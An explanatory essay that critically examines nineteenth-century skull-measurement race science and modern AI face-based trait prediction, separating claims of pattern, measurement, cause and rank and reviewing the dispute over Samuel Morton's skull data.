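# Nineteenth-Century Race Science and Claims That AI Reveals Innate Group Differences

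## What is being claimed when a model's output is read as an innate difference?

Scientific racism is the use of scientific methods, or the authority of science, to claim that human races form a biological hierarchy. In the nineteenth century, its practitioners measured skulls and faces, averaged the results by race and presented the averages as proof of natural rank. They drew on physiognomy, the practice of inferring character or ability from the face or body, which the US National Library of Medicine describes as a debunked pseudoscience. A similar inference has returned in the past decade with machine learning. Researchers train programs to predict sexuality, criminality, personality or politics from photographs, and some take a successful prediction as a sign that the groups differ by nature. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews,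 Smart and Birhane, 2024) lists sixteen studies that predict hidden traits from appearance. The practice has also reached labour economics and consumer software. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) derives personality scores from photographs of 96,000 business-school graduates, and *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality* (Dolan, 2026) describes chatbots that judge trustworthiness and competence from faces.

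Most of these studies are not about race, but the reasoning has the same form whichever two groups the photographs show. The steps are easier to see in a case that does not involve race.

*Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation* (Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang, 2024) used photographs of 591 people at an American university, all wearing identical black T-shirts and no jewellery or make-up, with their hair pulled back and their faces relaxed. From these pictures, a program predicted how liberal or conservative each person was. Its predictions correlated with the participants' own answers at r = .22 (0 means no linear relation, 1 a perfect one) after the researchers controlled for age, gender and ethnicity. They then applied a version of the model to official portraits of 3,401 politicians in the United States, Britain and Canada, where it separated liberals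 from conservatives weakly but better than chance, at r = .13. In the public significance statement, they took this to show a connection between politics and "inherent facial characteristics, which are largely beyond an individual's control", and added that such work could give insight into the role of hormones, genes and the developmental environment. This claim is milder than Wang and Kosinski's earlier one, which tied a sexual-orientation classifier to a theory of prenatal hormones, but it still infers something about people's bodies from a program's ability to sort their pictures.

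### How a model learns to separate two groups

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules written by hand. Training starts with a collection of examples, each labelled with the answer the model should reproduce, such as "liberal" or "conservative" for a photograph. The program turns the photograph into numbers and combines them using adjustable weights to produce a score. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the scores are worthless. A training procedure repeatedly compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The result is a mathematical function from pictures to scores, and the procedure does not require that function to use the features a person would think relevant.

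Kosinski and colleagues reduced each face to 256 numbers using an existing network, which other researchers had trained on 3.3 million pictures of 9,131 people to recognise individuals. A linear regression, essentially a weighted sum, then mapped the 256 numbers on to the political scale.

A flexible model can memorise its training examples, so a good score on them means little. Researchers therefore keep some labelled examples out of the training and test the model on those, which is called a held-out test. With so few participants, Kosinski and colleagues used a variant in which they fitted the model to everyone except one person, predicted that person, and started again for the next. This method guards well against memorised individuals but not against a quirk that runs through the whole collection, because the held-out pictures come from the same room, camera and pool of recruits. The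 politicians' portraits came from outside this collection, so they were a harder test, and the correlation was lower, as one would expect.

The simplest way to score a classifier is accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Accuracy misleads when one group is much larger than the other. If 95 of 100 patients survive, a program that predicts survival every time is 95% accurate but identifies none of the deaths. Many studies therefore report the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. *AI开始给人“看相”，还能预卜生死* (老孙去也, 2026) describes a Danish study of 27,660 emergency patients in which a model working only from photographs of faces reached an AUC of 0.80 for death within three days. If one patient who died in that time is paired with one who did not, the model gave the higher risk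 to the one who died in about 80 of 100 such pairs. This does not mean that any particular patient had an 80% chance of dying. For the politicians, a correlation of .13 corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.57, if the scores in both groups follow a bell curve.

### Four claims inside one

Between a score like that and a statement about human nature lie several separate claims. For any two groups they are:

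- Pattern: the pictures, scans or answers of the two groups differ in a way that a model can use, including for people outside its training data.
- Measurement: the model's output tracks the trait in its name, and does so in both groups.
- Cause: the difference is innate.
- Rank: the difference places one group above the other.

Any of these claims can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence. A high AUC is evidence for the pattern, but people very often cite it as evidence for the other three.

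The existence of a pattern is usually the least doubtful part of the claim. Andrews and colleagues, who are severe critics of this research, do not deny that the classifiers reached high accuracy or that they worked on held-out examples. They object that natural data always contain regularities, some from the world and some from how researchers collected and labelled the data, and that a classifier will use either kind. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) demonstrates this clearly with computer-generated faces. It used two commercial image models to make each face look gay or look straight, and newly trained classifiers told the two sets of results apart with 83 to 88% accuracy. On two halves of the same set, accuracy stayed between 50 and 53%, close to chance, so the method was not finding differences everywhere. The pattern cannot have come from the biology of the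 people shown, because they did not exist. It came from what the image models had learned about how gay and straight people are supposed to look.

Replication also tests the pattern. Replicating a study means repeating it, ideally with new data and different researchers, to see whether the result recurs. For example, another laboratory might photograph six hundred students in a different country and look for a correlation near .22. Finding one would make a fluke less likely, but it would do little to support the remaining claims, because a misleading cue that is common in one country's photographs may be just as common in another's.

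A measurement is valid if it gives the right answer to the question asked. A score has construct validity to the degree that it measures the trait it is meant to measure, so a depression questionnaire that picks up only a passing bad mood has little. Reliability, a different and more modest property, means giving the same answer each time. A kitchen scale that reads fifty grams heavy every morning is reliable even though it is wrong. A trained classifier is also reliable in one narrow sense, since it ordinarily gives the same photograph the same score, and this consistency can look like objectivity. Generative models often lack even this consistency. When Datta and colleagues sent OpenAI's image model an identical request five times, it sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

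A model trained on labelled examples predicts the judgement of whoever labelled them, as Andrews and colleagues point out. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026), which describes a system that assigns personality traits to faces, warns that the system's predictions reflect "perceived impressions rather than intrinsic personality". Safra and colleagues were less careful in naming what their score measured. They trained an algorithm to rate the trustworthiness of faces in portraits from 1500 to 2000, found that the ratings rose over the centuries, and concluded that people had come to trust one another more. Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, objected that methodological problems confound this conclusion and noted the resemblance to physiognomy. The ratings might equally have risen because painters changed how they liked their sitters to look.

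Researchers do collect evidence of validity, though it is laborious. *FaceKit* (2026) is a toolkit for studying rare diseases that takes 120 geometric measurements from a photograph of a face. Its developers checked the measurements against standard clinical terms. For patients described as having "widely spaced eyes", for example, the measured distance between the eyes should be larger than in a healthy reference group. The measurements differed from the reference group in the predicted direction for 62 of 84 terms, and the developers traced the misses to identifiable faults. The political study does moderately well by this standard. Its labels are people's own accounts of their politics, and the five questions behind them agree closely with one another (.94 on an index that normally runs from 0 to 1). But the correlation of .22 between the face score and the political score means that they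 share only about 5% of their variation, so the face score is a very poor measure of anyone's politics.

The claim about cause holds only if confounding does not explain the result. A confounder is a factor that produces a misleading association by influencing both the outcome and either group membership or how people enter the sample. For example, richer people may take more hot baths and also have healthier hearts, so a study that ignores wealth would wrongly credit the baths. In the political study, Andrews and colleagues suspect that head angle is a confounder, because the model relied on the parts of the face that change most in a picture when someone tips their head forward. Kosinski and colleagues had anticipated this objection and thought a large effect unlikely. Even if they are right, ruling out head angle does not show that the difference is innate. Andrews and colleagues hold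 that only controlled, experimental biological evidence could show that. This is perhaps too strict, since twin and adoption studies also bear on inheritance, but a classifier's accuracy is neither kind of evidence.

### What "innate" adds

Here, an innate difference means a difference in group averages caused by inherited biology rather than by environment, treatment or measurement. People can easily mistake several weaker ideas for it.

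One claim is that the difference is real. The faces of the Danish patients did carry information about who would die, and doctors have long looked for pallor, sunken eyes and wasting. These are signs of illness, which the patients need not have been born with. *Can names shape facial appearance* found that people could match adults' faces to their first names more often than chance would allow, but could not do so for children. A learned model also found that adults who shared a name had more similar faces than adults who did not, but found no such resemblance among children. Artificially ageing the children's faces did not produce the match either. If the match arose only because parents of a certain ancestry, and so of a certain appearance, favoured certain names, we would expect it in children as well. The paper's explanation is that people grow into the expectations that go with a name,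 and Hebrew University's *What's in a Name?* (2024) describes the match as something that develops with age. Whether or not that explanation is right, the results show that a model can find a real pattern in adults' faces that was absent in childhood.

A trait can also be beyond a person's control without being innate, since nobody chooses a childhood illness or their parents' income. Even a trait present at birth may not be innate, because environmental exposure to alcohol or nicotine in the womb can alter the face.

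Kosinski and colleagues are more open about this range of causes than the word "inherent" suggests. They describe three routes by which faces and politics could become linked. People may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until that person becomes so. A common factor may shape both face and outlook, such as genes, hormones, social class or living conditions. Or the outlook may shape the face, through diet, drink, sunlight and habitual expression. Given so many routes, they argue, it would be extraordinary if no link existed. This is a fair argument that a link exists but a poor one for an innate cause, since most of the routes run through society or habit. Even the jaw, which is partly inherited, has its effect in their account only because of how other people respond to it. They also cite twin studies in which genes account for over half of the variation in facial features and in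 political orientation, but two traits can both be heritable without the same genes affecting both. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can your face predict your salary*, the economists who scored business graduates also considered several links between face and personality, including genetics, hormone exposure and the way others perceive a face. A correlation with salary cannot show which of these is responsible.

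A claim about racial difference becomes scientific racism when it ranks the races as better or worse. Kosinski and colleagues make no such ranking of the groups they compare, and it would sound odd if they did, because few people think that a larger lower face, the one visible feature they linked to conservatism, makes anyone better or worse. With intelligence or honesty, the ranking is easy to miss because the trait's name already implies that more is better. This happened when Samuel Morton's readers took skull volume for mental capacity. *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (Stark and Hutson, 2022) defines the modern practice as the use of software to infer or create hierarchies of people's character, capabilities or prospects from their physical or behavioural characteristics. It also calls this logic intrinsic to computer vision applied to humans, which seems too broad. The Danish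 model orders patients by risk, and no one concludes that the sicker patients are inferior. The person doing the ranking has to supply the standard of better and worse, because no measurement can. Even a trait that everyone agreed to prize would rank only the groups' averages. At an AUC of 0.57, a random member of the "lower" group outscores a random member of the "higher" one in 43 of every 100 pairs.

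## How did nineteenth-century researchers turn body measurements into racial rankings?

To rank races by skulls and faces, nineteenth-century race scientists had to choose a set of races, a part of the body to measure and a meaning for the result, and they could have chosen differently at each step. The Paris surgeon Paul Broca (1824–1880), best known for locating a brain region that speech depends on, is the most useful example because he explained his reasoning at length. He co-founded the Société d'Anthropologie de Paris in 1859 and, as Sommer (2024) recounts in *Codifying a Diagrammatics of 'Race'*, defined much of the standard method of skull measurement.

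### Sorting people into races

Many researchers started from the work of Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, an anatomist at Göttingen. By 1795 he had divided humanity into Caucasian, Mongolian, Ethiopian, American and Malay varieties, based on skull shape as well as skin, hair and features. He believed that all people belonged to one species and that the varieties shaded into one another, and he defended the abilities of Africans against writers who doubted them. But he also called the Caucasian skull the most beautiful and thought it was the original form from which the others had departed, so later readers could easily find a ranking in his scheme. Sommer traces how Samuel Morton, a Philadelphia physician and skull collector, replaced Blumenbach's comparison by eye with strict measurement. Morton's tables put the varieties that Blumenbach had seen as continuous in separate rows, one above another.

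Researchers also chose how many racial types to compare. In an 1864 essay, which Theories of Race's *Paul Broca* reprints in part, Broca pointed out that Blumenbach had five types, Georges Cuvier three and Pierre Bérard fifteen, depending on which characteristics each man thought important. He wrote that some peoples fitted two types, such as Abyssinians, whom he described as Caucasian in form and Ethiopian in colour. He called the racial type "fictitious" and warned of a "tendency to personify abstractions". In an 1866 article, which he later reprinted in *Mémoires d'anthropologie*, he repeated that the types had no real existence.

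Broca considered local populations, such as Basques or Berbers, to be races in the exact sense of the word, but he ranked brains using larger groups. He pooled Swedish, German, English and Anglo-American skulls into one "Teutonic" average, although the English skulls held about 98 cubic centimetres more than the Anglo-American ones. That difference is nearly as large as the 103 cubic centimetres between the Anglo-American skulls and those of people born in Africa. It may well be an accident of sampling, since there were only a handful of English skulls, but the same doubt applies to the conclusions Broca drew from eight Australian skulls.

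### Choosing what to measure

The Dutch anatomist and trained artist Petrus Camper devised the facial angle in the eighteenth century. He drew one line from the opening of the ear to the base of the nose and another from the front of the upper jaw to the forehead, and measured the angle between them. Camper gave an orang-utan 58 degrees, an African 70 and a European 80, with Greek statues higher still. The top of the scale was therefore a sculptor's ideal that living people did not necessarily match. The angle depends on the jaw as much as on the forehead, so people with equally large brains can have quite different angles. Cuvier and Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire nevertheless linked the angle to the brain in 1795, on the theory that the brain develops less when the jaws are large.

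In the 1840s the Swedish anatomist Anders Retzius introduced the cephalic index, the width of the skull as a percentage of its length. A skull 18 cm long and 13.5 cm wide has an index of 75. Retzius used the index to separate long heads from round ones, and many of his contemporaries considered the long-headed peoples more advanced. On this measure alone, many Africans and Aboriginal Australians fall into the same long-headed group as the Swedes. Retzius placed them in a separate group by combining the index with a judgement of how far the jaw projected.

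Researchers who cared most about intellect preferred cranial capacity, the volume of the braincase, which at least had an obvious connection with the brain. To measure it, they plugged the openings of a skull, filled it with seed or lead shot and poured the contents into a measuring cylinder.

Nothing in anatomy required these choices, and other measurements produced different rankings. Later in the century, anatomists who compared whole skeletons found that black people had long shins relative to their thighs, as orang-utans do. But when they compared the thigh with the upper arm, Lapps and Inuit came closest to the apes, black people were furthest away and Europeans fell in between. In *Measuring Heads*, the historian of science Stephen Jay Gould wrote that the body can be measured "in a thousand ways", and that an investigator who already believes a group inferior can pick the few measurements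 that place it near the apes. It would have been fairer to decide in advance which measurements to take and what they would mean, and then to report them all.

### Reducing each race to an average

Broca sensibly used averages because a single skull is a poor guide to any population. He observed that two brothers sometimes differ more than two men of different races. He therefore wanted to measure large numbers of people, picked at random, using uniform procedures. He complained that researchers who disagreed had often used different landmarks. Even the measured length of an arm could vary by more than a centimetre depending on how the person held it.

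His instructions of 1875 made this a routine. According to Sommer, the anthropologist grouped skulls from the same place into a series, numbered each on the forehead, and took one measurement on every skull before starting the next, entering the results in a printed register. From these he calculated a *crâne moyen*, an average skull, which represented the racial type in comparisons with other types but need not have matched any real skull.

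Averages did not show how far the groups overlapped. If brothers can differ more than men of different races, then a man's race is a poor predictor of the size or shape of his head, however precisely the means are calculated. Broca asked researchers to record the highest and lowest values as well, partly to judge whether a race was "pure", but his rankings compared means. Publishing the whole distribution for each group would have shown the overlap. Gustave Le Bon, a French physician who thought averages artificial, came close to this in 1879 by sorting skulls into size classes. Others doubted the samples. The German physician Johann Lucae complained in 1861 that collections were small, that their owners used different methods, and that without good drawings nobody could measure the skulls again.

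### Treating size as intellect

In 1861, Broca's society debated the connection between brain size and intelligence after the anatomist Louis Pierre Gratiolet denied that size mattered. Broca began his reply with evidence about individuals. The psychiatrist Jean-Baptiste Parchappe had compared the brains of two celebrated men, Cuvier and the surgeon Guillaume Dupuytren, with the average and reported a difference of 2%. Broca checked the arithmetic and found that the figure should have been more than 20%. Parchappe had also measured the heads of ten labourers and ten professors or magistrates, and the professional men's heads were larger in every dimension he took.

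Broca's correction was right, but the evidence was weak. Two famous men are a very small sample. The professional men were slightly taller than the labourers and had probably eaten better as children, so their larger heads may have had nothing to do with their talents.

To extend the argument to races, he needed a measure of each race's intelligence that did not depend on the skull, but he had none. He proposed instead to compare races whose intellectual inequality he considered *tout à fait évidente* (quite obvious), and held that the superiority of Europeans over Africans, American Indians and Australians was certain enough to serve as a starting point. He then took the skull volumes that Morton had measured and set the Australian average at 100, which put the African average at 111.6 and the Germanic at 124.8. He thought these figures expressed the intellectual hierarchy of the three races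 fairly exactly.

But he had assumed that hierarchy to choose the races, so the figures could not confirm it. At most, they showed that the groups of skulls in one collection differed in average size. Testing the hierarchy would have required evidence of what people in each group could do with similar schooling and lives, gathered by someone who did not know the skull measurements.

### Keeping the measurements that fit

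Broca openly stated that one could conclude nothing from a slight difference in volume between races. But when the difference was large and coincided with an "equally evident" intellectual inequality, he held that one had to connect the two. Under this rule, a large difference in the expected direction counts as evidence for the ranking, but no result would count against it.

Broca's reworking of Parchappe's other figures shows how much the choice of measurement could matter. Parchappe had added two diameters and three curves for each skull, and his totals for Africans and Europeans differed by only about 1.3%. Broca called this the most faulty method of all. He multiplied the two diameters instead and got a difference of 12%. He was right that adding lengths understates a difference in volume, but if two lengths are each 1.3% greater, their product is only about 2.6% greater. Most of the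 increase must therefore have come from leaving out the three curves, on which the groups differed much less. Broca also rejected the anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann's finding of equal brain volumes, because Tiedemann had filled the skulls with millet, which packs unevenly.

Larger bodies tend to go with larger brains, so a critic could attribute the small skulls of some peoples to their small stature. Broca doubted this explanation and added that it could not apply to Africans, who were as tall as Europeans and at least as strong. He then treated their strength as further evidence of intellectual inferiority. He argued that because their nerves were thicker, more of their brain must serve movement and the senses, leaving even less for thought.

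Broca sometimes gave up a measurement when the results contradicted the racial ranking. In 1862 he examined the length of the forearm relative to the upper arm. Other anatomists considered a high ratio ape-like. Africans had a ratio of about .79 and Europeans about .74, which fit the ranking. But the few Inuit, Australian and Khoikhoi skeletons he had were all close to .70, which made them less ape-like than Europeans. Broca concluded that a long forearm could no longer be called a mark of inferiority, though he could equally have concluded that the ranking was wrong.

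Cranial capacity also failed to give the expected ranking at the top of the scale. In 1873 Broca acknowledged that a table of skull volumes would place Inuit, Lapps, Malays and Tartars above the most civilised Europeans. He decided that a large brain did not prove superiority but still treated a small one as a sign of inferiority, so he kept using the measure for comparisons that gave the result he expected.

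Gould describes Broca's data as honest, and the exceptions are known because Broca published them, so none of this amounts to fraud. In a passage quoted in Theories of Race, Gould concluded that the facts had been "gathered selectively and then manipulated unconsciously". Gould was guessing that the manipulation was unconscious, but the selection is visible in Broca's arguments, where he looked for faults in results that contradicted the racial ranking and was much easier on those that agreed with it.

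### Declaring the order fixed

In Morton's skull collection, Broca found a possible environmental cause of the gaps between group averages. The skulls of black people born in Africa averaged 1,371 cubic centimetres, while those of black people born in America averaged 1,324. Broca suggested that slavery seemed to have reduced the size of the brain, but he did not pursue the idea and used the higher figure to represent Africans. The comparison is weak because it includes only twelve American-born skulls. Still, if Broca believed that living conditions could change skull volume by 3 or 4%, he had reason to ask how much of the gap with Europeans they might explain. He could have compared people of the same ancestry living in different conditions.

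Most of his colleagues treated the differences as inborn. Le Bon wrote that the physical and intellectual differences between peoples were profound and "apportées en naissant" (brought with them at birth), and that education would need centuries to remove them. Even Gratiolet, who opposed Broca on brain size, believed in a hierarchy. He claimed that in the "less perfectible" races the joints at the front of the skull closed early and stopped the growth of the front of the brain. He and Broca largely agreed on who ranked highest, though they disagreed about which feature of the head mattered.

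The question of whether racial differences were permanent became a dispute about origins. Monogenists held that all people came from one stock and had diverged as they spread, whether through climate, habits or some other cause. Polygenists held that the races had arisen separately, which made them something like different species. Besides evidence from skulls, monogenists could point to the Bible and to the fact that people of every race could have children together. Polygenists replied that climate had never been known to turn a white population black, and that some crosses between races were less fertile than others. Broca took an intermediate position, holding that unions between similar peoples, such as Celts and Saxons, were fully fertile, but that those between Europeans and Khoikhoi were less so. He thought it was impossible to determine how many original human species there had been.

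Whether human groups share an origin does not determine whether they are equal. Blumenbach and the English physician James Cowles Prichard used common descent to argue for human kinship, but John Bachman, a clergyman in South Carolina, also believed in a common origin and defended slavery as ordained by God. Broca used Bachman's example to argue that if all people had started equal, a slaveholder could claim that some had degraded themselves and deserved their condition. If Africans had their own origin, he argued, Europeans had no right over them except force. Broca could therefore accept a racial ranking and still condemn slavery. But his argument required him to treat Africans and Europeans as equals in their right to rule, although he had spent years arguing that they were unequal in intellect.

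Josiah Nott, a physician and slaveholder in Mobile, Alabama, and George Gliddon, an English-born lecturer on ancient Egypt, argued in *Types of Mankind* (1854) that racial differences were permanent. They combined Samuel Morton's skull measurements with Egyptian paintings in which they recognised modern Africans and Europeans. Since the same types had existed thousands of years earlier, they reasoned, climate had not produced them and education would not change them. The paintings also showed black people as servants and captives, and Nott and Gliddon took this as evidence of a natural position rather than a result of Egyptian wars and politics. Nott argued that black people fared better enslaved than free, which would make emancipation cruel as well as useless.

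The rankings reached people in power. In 1844 Gliddon sent Morton's books to John C. Calhoun, then Secretary of State, who was defending slavery against British criticism. Sommer notes that statesmen used the polygenists' books to portray slavery as natural. Many Southern clergymen, however, disliked polygenism because it contradicted Genesis, and they already had biblical arguments for slavery. Slavery therefore did not depend on skull measurement, though the measurements gave its defenders a secular argument with numbers in it.

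Contemporaries disputed the whole procedure. Prichard argued for the unity of humankind, and the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, drew on Prichard when he attacked Morton and *Types of Mankind* in 1854. Doubts also arose within the Paris school. Theories of Race reports that Broca's student Paul Topinard described races in 1879 as "fixed realities with permanent characteristics" but had also called race "only a subjective notion". By 1892 his doubts had grown, and he no longer mentioned racial ranking.

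### Criminals and composite faces

The same method could sort people within a single country. Physiognomy, the idea that a face reveals character, had been popular in Europe since the Swiss pastor Johann Kaspar Lavater published his essays on it in the late eighteenth century. Jaeger, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy*, cite an official British report of 1898 that encouraged teachers to identify "feeble-minded" children partly by asking whether a child looked "stupid or bright". Many people still believe in physiognomy. In the same paper, 52% of 2,624 people in a representative Dutch sample agreed at least slightly that faces reveal personality. Those who thought personality was biologically determined were somewhat more likely to agree, though the correlation was only .16.

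Cesare Lombroso, an Italian physician, applied the idea to crime. Around 1870 he examined the skull of Giuseppe Villella, a convicted thief from Calabria, and noticed a hollow at the back that he associated with lower animals. He concluded that some criminals were throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution, a type that became known as the "born criminal". *L'uomo delinquente* (1876) reported on 66 skulls and 832 living prisoners. Lombroso counted large jaws, high cheekbones, handle-shaped ears and insensitivity to pain among the signs of the type. He classed these features as primitive partly because he attributed them to "savages", so his argument assumed the racial ranking.

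Lombroso lacked a proper comparison group of law-abiding people from the same regions and social class as the prisoners. If poor southern Italians were more likely to go to prison, any feature common among them would look like a mark of crime. He did use soldiers and other groups for some comparisons, but their backgrounds did not match the prisoners'. His critics saw the problem, and in 1889 delegates at a congress in Paris set up a commission to compare at least a hundred criminals with a hundred honest people, but it never carried out the work. The English prison doctor Charles Goring later made a much larger comparison.

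Francis Galton, the English statistician who coined the word "eugenics", tried to average faces. In the late 1870s he obtained portraits of convicts from Edmund Du Cane, the head of the English prison system, and grouped them by type of offence. He lined up portraits of the same size and pose and exposed them one after another on a single photographic plate, giving each an equal share of the full exposure. Features that most of the faces shared came out clearly, while individual peculiarities blurred.

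Galton blended portraits of criminals into composites, hoping to bring out the typical face of each class of criminal, but the composites looked more respectable than the men in them. He decided that the villainous irregularities had cancelled out and left the face of a man liable to fall into crime. But blending portraits always produces a face, whether or not the people in them share a type, and Galton had no matching composite of law-abiding men of the same age and class. He therefore could not tell whether the face had anything to do with crime.

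Galton got a different result when he included a comparison group. In 1882 he and the physician Frederick Mahomed made composite photographs of more than 400 patients with tuberculosis, a disease many doctors thought had its own characteristic face. They also photographed patients with other illnesses. When they compared the two sets, they found no special type of face among the tuberculosis patients.

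## Did Samuel Morton's error lie in his measurements or in his reasoning?

Broca took his racial averages from skulls that Samuel Morton had measured in Philadelphia, and Nott and Gliddon used Morton's measurements to argue that racial differences were permanent. Since 1978, scholars have disputed whether Morton's prejudices distorted the figures. If he misjudged the skulls' volumes, he could have fixed the problem with a better filling material or an assistant who did not know where each skull came from, but if he measured well and reasoned badly, more careful measurement would not have corrected his conclusion. The evidence points mostly to bad reasoning, although one part of the charge against his measurements is still hard to test.

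### Seed and lead shot

Morton (1799–1851) received skulls from friends, traders, travellers and grave-robbers, and by his death he owned about a thousand. For *Crania Americana* (1839), he and an assistant filled each skull with white pepper seed and recorded its volume in cubic inches (one is about 16 cubic centimetres). He sorted the skulls into Blumenbach's five varieties and calculated an average for each. Caucasians had the largest average at 87 cubic inches, followed by Mongolians at 83, Malays at 81, Native Americans at 80 and Africans, whom he called Ethiopians, at 78. The largest and smallest averages differed by about 10%.

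Seed was a poor filling because the grains were light, uneven in size and easy to compress (Weisberg and Paul, 2016, *Morton, Gould, and Bias*). Morton also found mistakes in his assistant's work. By 1841 he had begun remeasuring the skulls himself, using lead shot an eighth of an inch across. He presented the results for 623 skulls in *Observations on the Size of the Brain in Various Races and Families* in October 1849. Caucasians now averaged 92 cubic inches, Malays 85, Africans 83 and Native Americans 79, so Africans had moved above Native Americans.

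These later figures are less comparable than they look because they are not all averages for whole races. According to Richards, in *The beautiful skulls of Schiller and the Georgian girl*, 92 is the average for the "Teutonic family", the highest of the eight families into which Morton divided the Caucasians. The figure of 83 is also for the highest of four families in its group, which included Australians. The Native American figure, however, is an average of three subgroups.

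### Gould's argument from the two fillings

Stephen Jay Gould reanalyzed Morton's data in a 1978 article in *Science* and again in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accepted the shot measurements, because shot barely compresses and gives nearly the same volume each time. He calculated that when Morton replaced seed with shot, the African average rose by 5.4 cubic inches, the Native American by 2.2 and the Caucasian by 1.8.

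Gould argued that if seed were merely imprecise, all the groups should have changed by about the same amount. To him, the larger African rise suggested that Morton had underfilled African skulls in 1839, when the method allowed it. Gould thought Morton had done this without realising, perhaps by pressing seed hard into a small Caucasian skull and filling a large African one lightly. He took Morton's publication of his data as a sign of good faith.

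For this argument to work, both averages should come from the same skulls, and outside the Native American group they did not. Morton had published individual seed measurements only for Native Americans. For every other group he gave only an average, a maximum and a minimum, so Gould had to work out from later catalogues which skulls Morton had used. Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, notes that Gould could trace only 18 of the 29 African skulls and 19 of the 49 Caucasian ones. Morton had apparently borrowed the rest and returned them before he changed to shot. A group's average may therefore have risen because shot and seed gave different readings, or because the missing skulls were small.

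The borrowed skulls would have had to be quite unusual to explain the whole result. If the change of filling really added only 2 cubic inches to the African skulls, the eleven missing skulls would have had to average about 72 cubic inches by seed, and the other eighteen about 81, to produce Gould's figure of 5.4. That difference is as large as the one Morton reported between Africans and Caucasians. It could happen with so few skulls, especially if Gould's list of them was partly wrong, but that explanation needs evidence.

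### Measuring the skulls again

Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Science*, remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls for which Morton had published a volume. After adjusting for the difference in method, they found only seven skulls for which his figure differed from theirs by more than 5.5%, their threshold for a mismeasurement. Morton had overestimated three, including a native African and an Egyptian whom he considered "Negro", which is the opposite of what Gould's theory would predict. The four he underestimated were all Native American. Prejudice might explain that, but Native Americans made up about half of the collection, and four skulls are too few to show a pattern.

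Lewis and colleagues concluded that Morton had not manipulated his data. Weisberg and Paul replied that the remeasurement could not support this conclusion, because it checked the shot figures, which Gould had already accepted, while his charge concerned the seed figures of 1839. Weisberg and Paul are right, since confirming the shot figures does not show whether Morton's earlier seed measurements were biased. If anything, accurate shot figures help Gould, who needed them as the standard for judging the seed figures. When the journal invited Lewis and colleagues to respond, they declined and referred readers to their original paper.

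That paper does contain some evidence about seed that Weisberg and Paul do not mention in their reply. Lewis and colleagues compared the seed and shot volumes of individual Native American skulls and found changes ranging from a gain of 12 cubic inches to a loss of 10. One Peruvian skull gained 12 and another lost 5.5. Errors that vary this much within one group look more like clumsy measuring than consistent prejudice. But the comparison covers only Native American skulls, so it cannot show whether Morton treated African and Caucasian skulls differently.

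Richards defends Morton differently, arguing that if prejudice had shaped the seed figures, Morton would have had no reason to discard them and remeasure everything with a method that raised the African average. This is good evidence against deliberate fraud, but weaker evidence against Gould's actual claim that Morton distorted the figures unconsciously and then adopted a method that made such distortion difficult. Richards also argues that the assistant, not Morton, took the seed measurements. In other accounts the two men shared the work, and an assistant could have had the same expectations as his employer.

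Mitchell found the most direct evidence in Morton's copy of his 1840 catalogue. Beside the printed entries, Morton had written volumes for at least 51 skulls, none of them from the Native American group. Mitchell identified these volumes as seed measurements because they predate the change to shot and often differ from the shot volumes Morton later published. When he compared seed and shot volumes for the same skulls, he found an average rise of 3.4 cubic inches for 22 Caucasian skulls and 1.9 for five African ones, so in this sample seed had underestimated the Caucasian skulls by more. The Malay skulls showed a larger rise, but it depended on a single outlier. The other groups did not differ significantly.

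Five African skulls are a very small sample. None of them gained more than 4 cubic inches, so if they were typical, Gould's average gain of 5.4 must be wrong. But nobody knows why Morton wrote down these five, and the other 24 individual seed measurements are still missing. So Mitchell accepts that Gould could still be right, but finds no support for him in the only relevant figures known. That seems the fairest reading. Gould's suspicion was reasonable in 1978, but the evidence gathered since has made it less likely to be correct.

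### Which skulls went into an average

Gould also argued that Morton's averages, when calculated properly, showed no racial differences worth mentioning. His recalculation put every group between 83 and 86 cubic inches. Lewis and colleagues found that this result came partly from mistakes and arbitrary exclusions. Gould had entered the Caucasian average as 85 when it should have been 87. For Native Americans, he left out peoples represented by fewer than four skulls and, in the 1849 data, any skull that Morton had not previously measured with seed. Dropping the second restriction lowers his Native American figure from 86 to about 83.

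Gould was also wrong to say that Morton concealed the high averages of some Native American peoples. *Crania Americana* gives averages for individual peoples at least a dozen times, and Morton remarked in print that the Iroquois average was within two cubic inches of the Caucasian average.

These corrections do not settle what an average for "Native Americans" should represent. Gould preferred to average each people first and then average the results, so that a people with many skulls would not dominate. Richards objects that this treats every people as equally numerous, and neither Gould nor Morton knew the real proportions. But a simple average of all the skulls depends on what Morton's suppliers happened to send. He had 33 Peruvian skulls in 1839 and 155 in 1849. In the 1839 data the two methods give almost the same average, 79.9 and 80.2, so Morton gained nothing by his choice. Their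 agreement does not show that the skulls were a fair sample of the peoples of two continents.

Morton's sorting of the Egyptian skulls was worse. Asher (2024), in *Could 19th-Century Authors Have Noticed Bergmann's "Rule" in Humans?*, finds that Morton apparently used large size as one reason to classify some of them as "Pelasgic", meaning of Greek ancestry. Assigning skulls to a European group because they are big raises that group's average, so Morton's beliefs could affect the result even if he measured every skull accurately. To avoid this, he would have had to assign each skull to a group from burial records or other evidence before looking at its size.

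### Tiedemann's opposite conclusion

Friedrich Tiedemann had measured skulls with millet for the same purpose before Morton published, weighing the millet in troy ounces instead of measuring its volume. Broca later rejected his measurements. In *On the Brain of the Negro, Compared with That of the European*, Tiedemann told the Royal Society in London in 1836 that he wanted to test the view, held by Camper, Cuvier and others, that Africans were inferior to Europeans and closer to apes. He reported on 248 skulls that year and published a larger set in German in 1837. He concluded that anatomy gave no grounds for placing Africans below Europeans in morals or intellect, and he condemned the slave trade.

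Tiedemann never published an average for each race, but Mitchell calculated them from Tiedemann's tables. These averages can be compared with Morton's seed averages. The number of skulls is in brackets.

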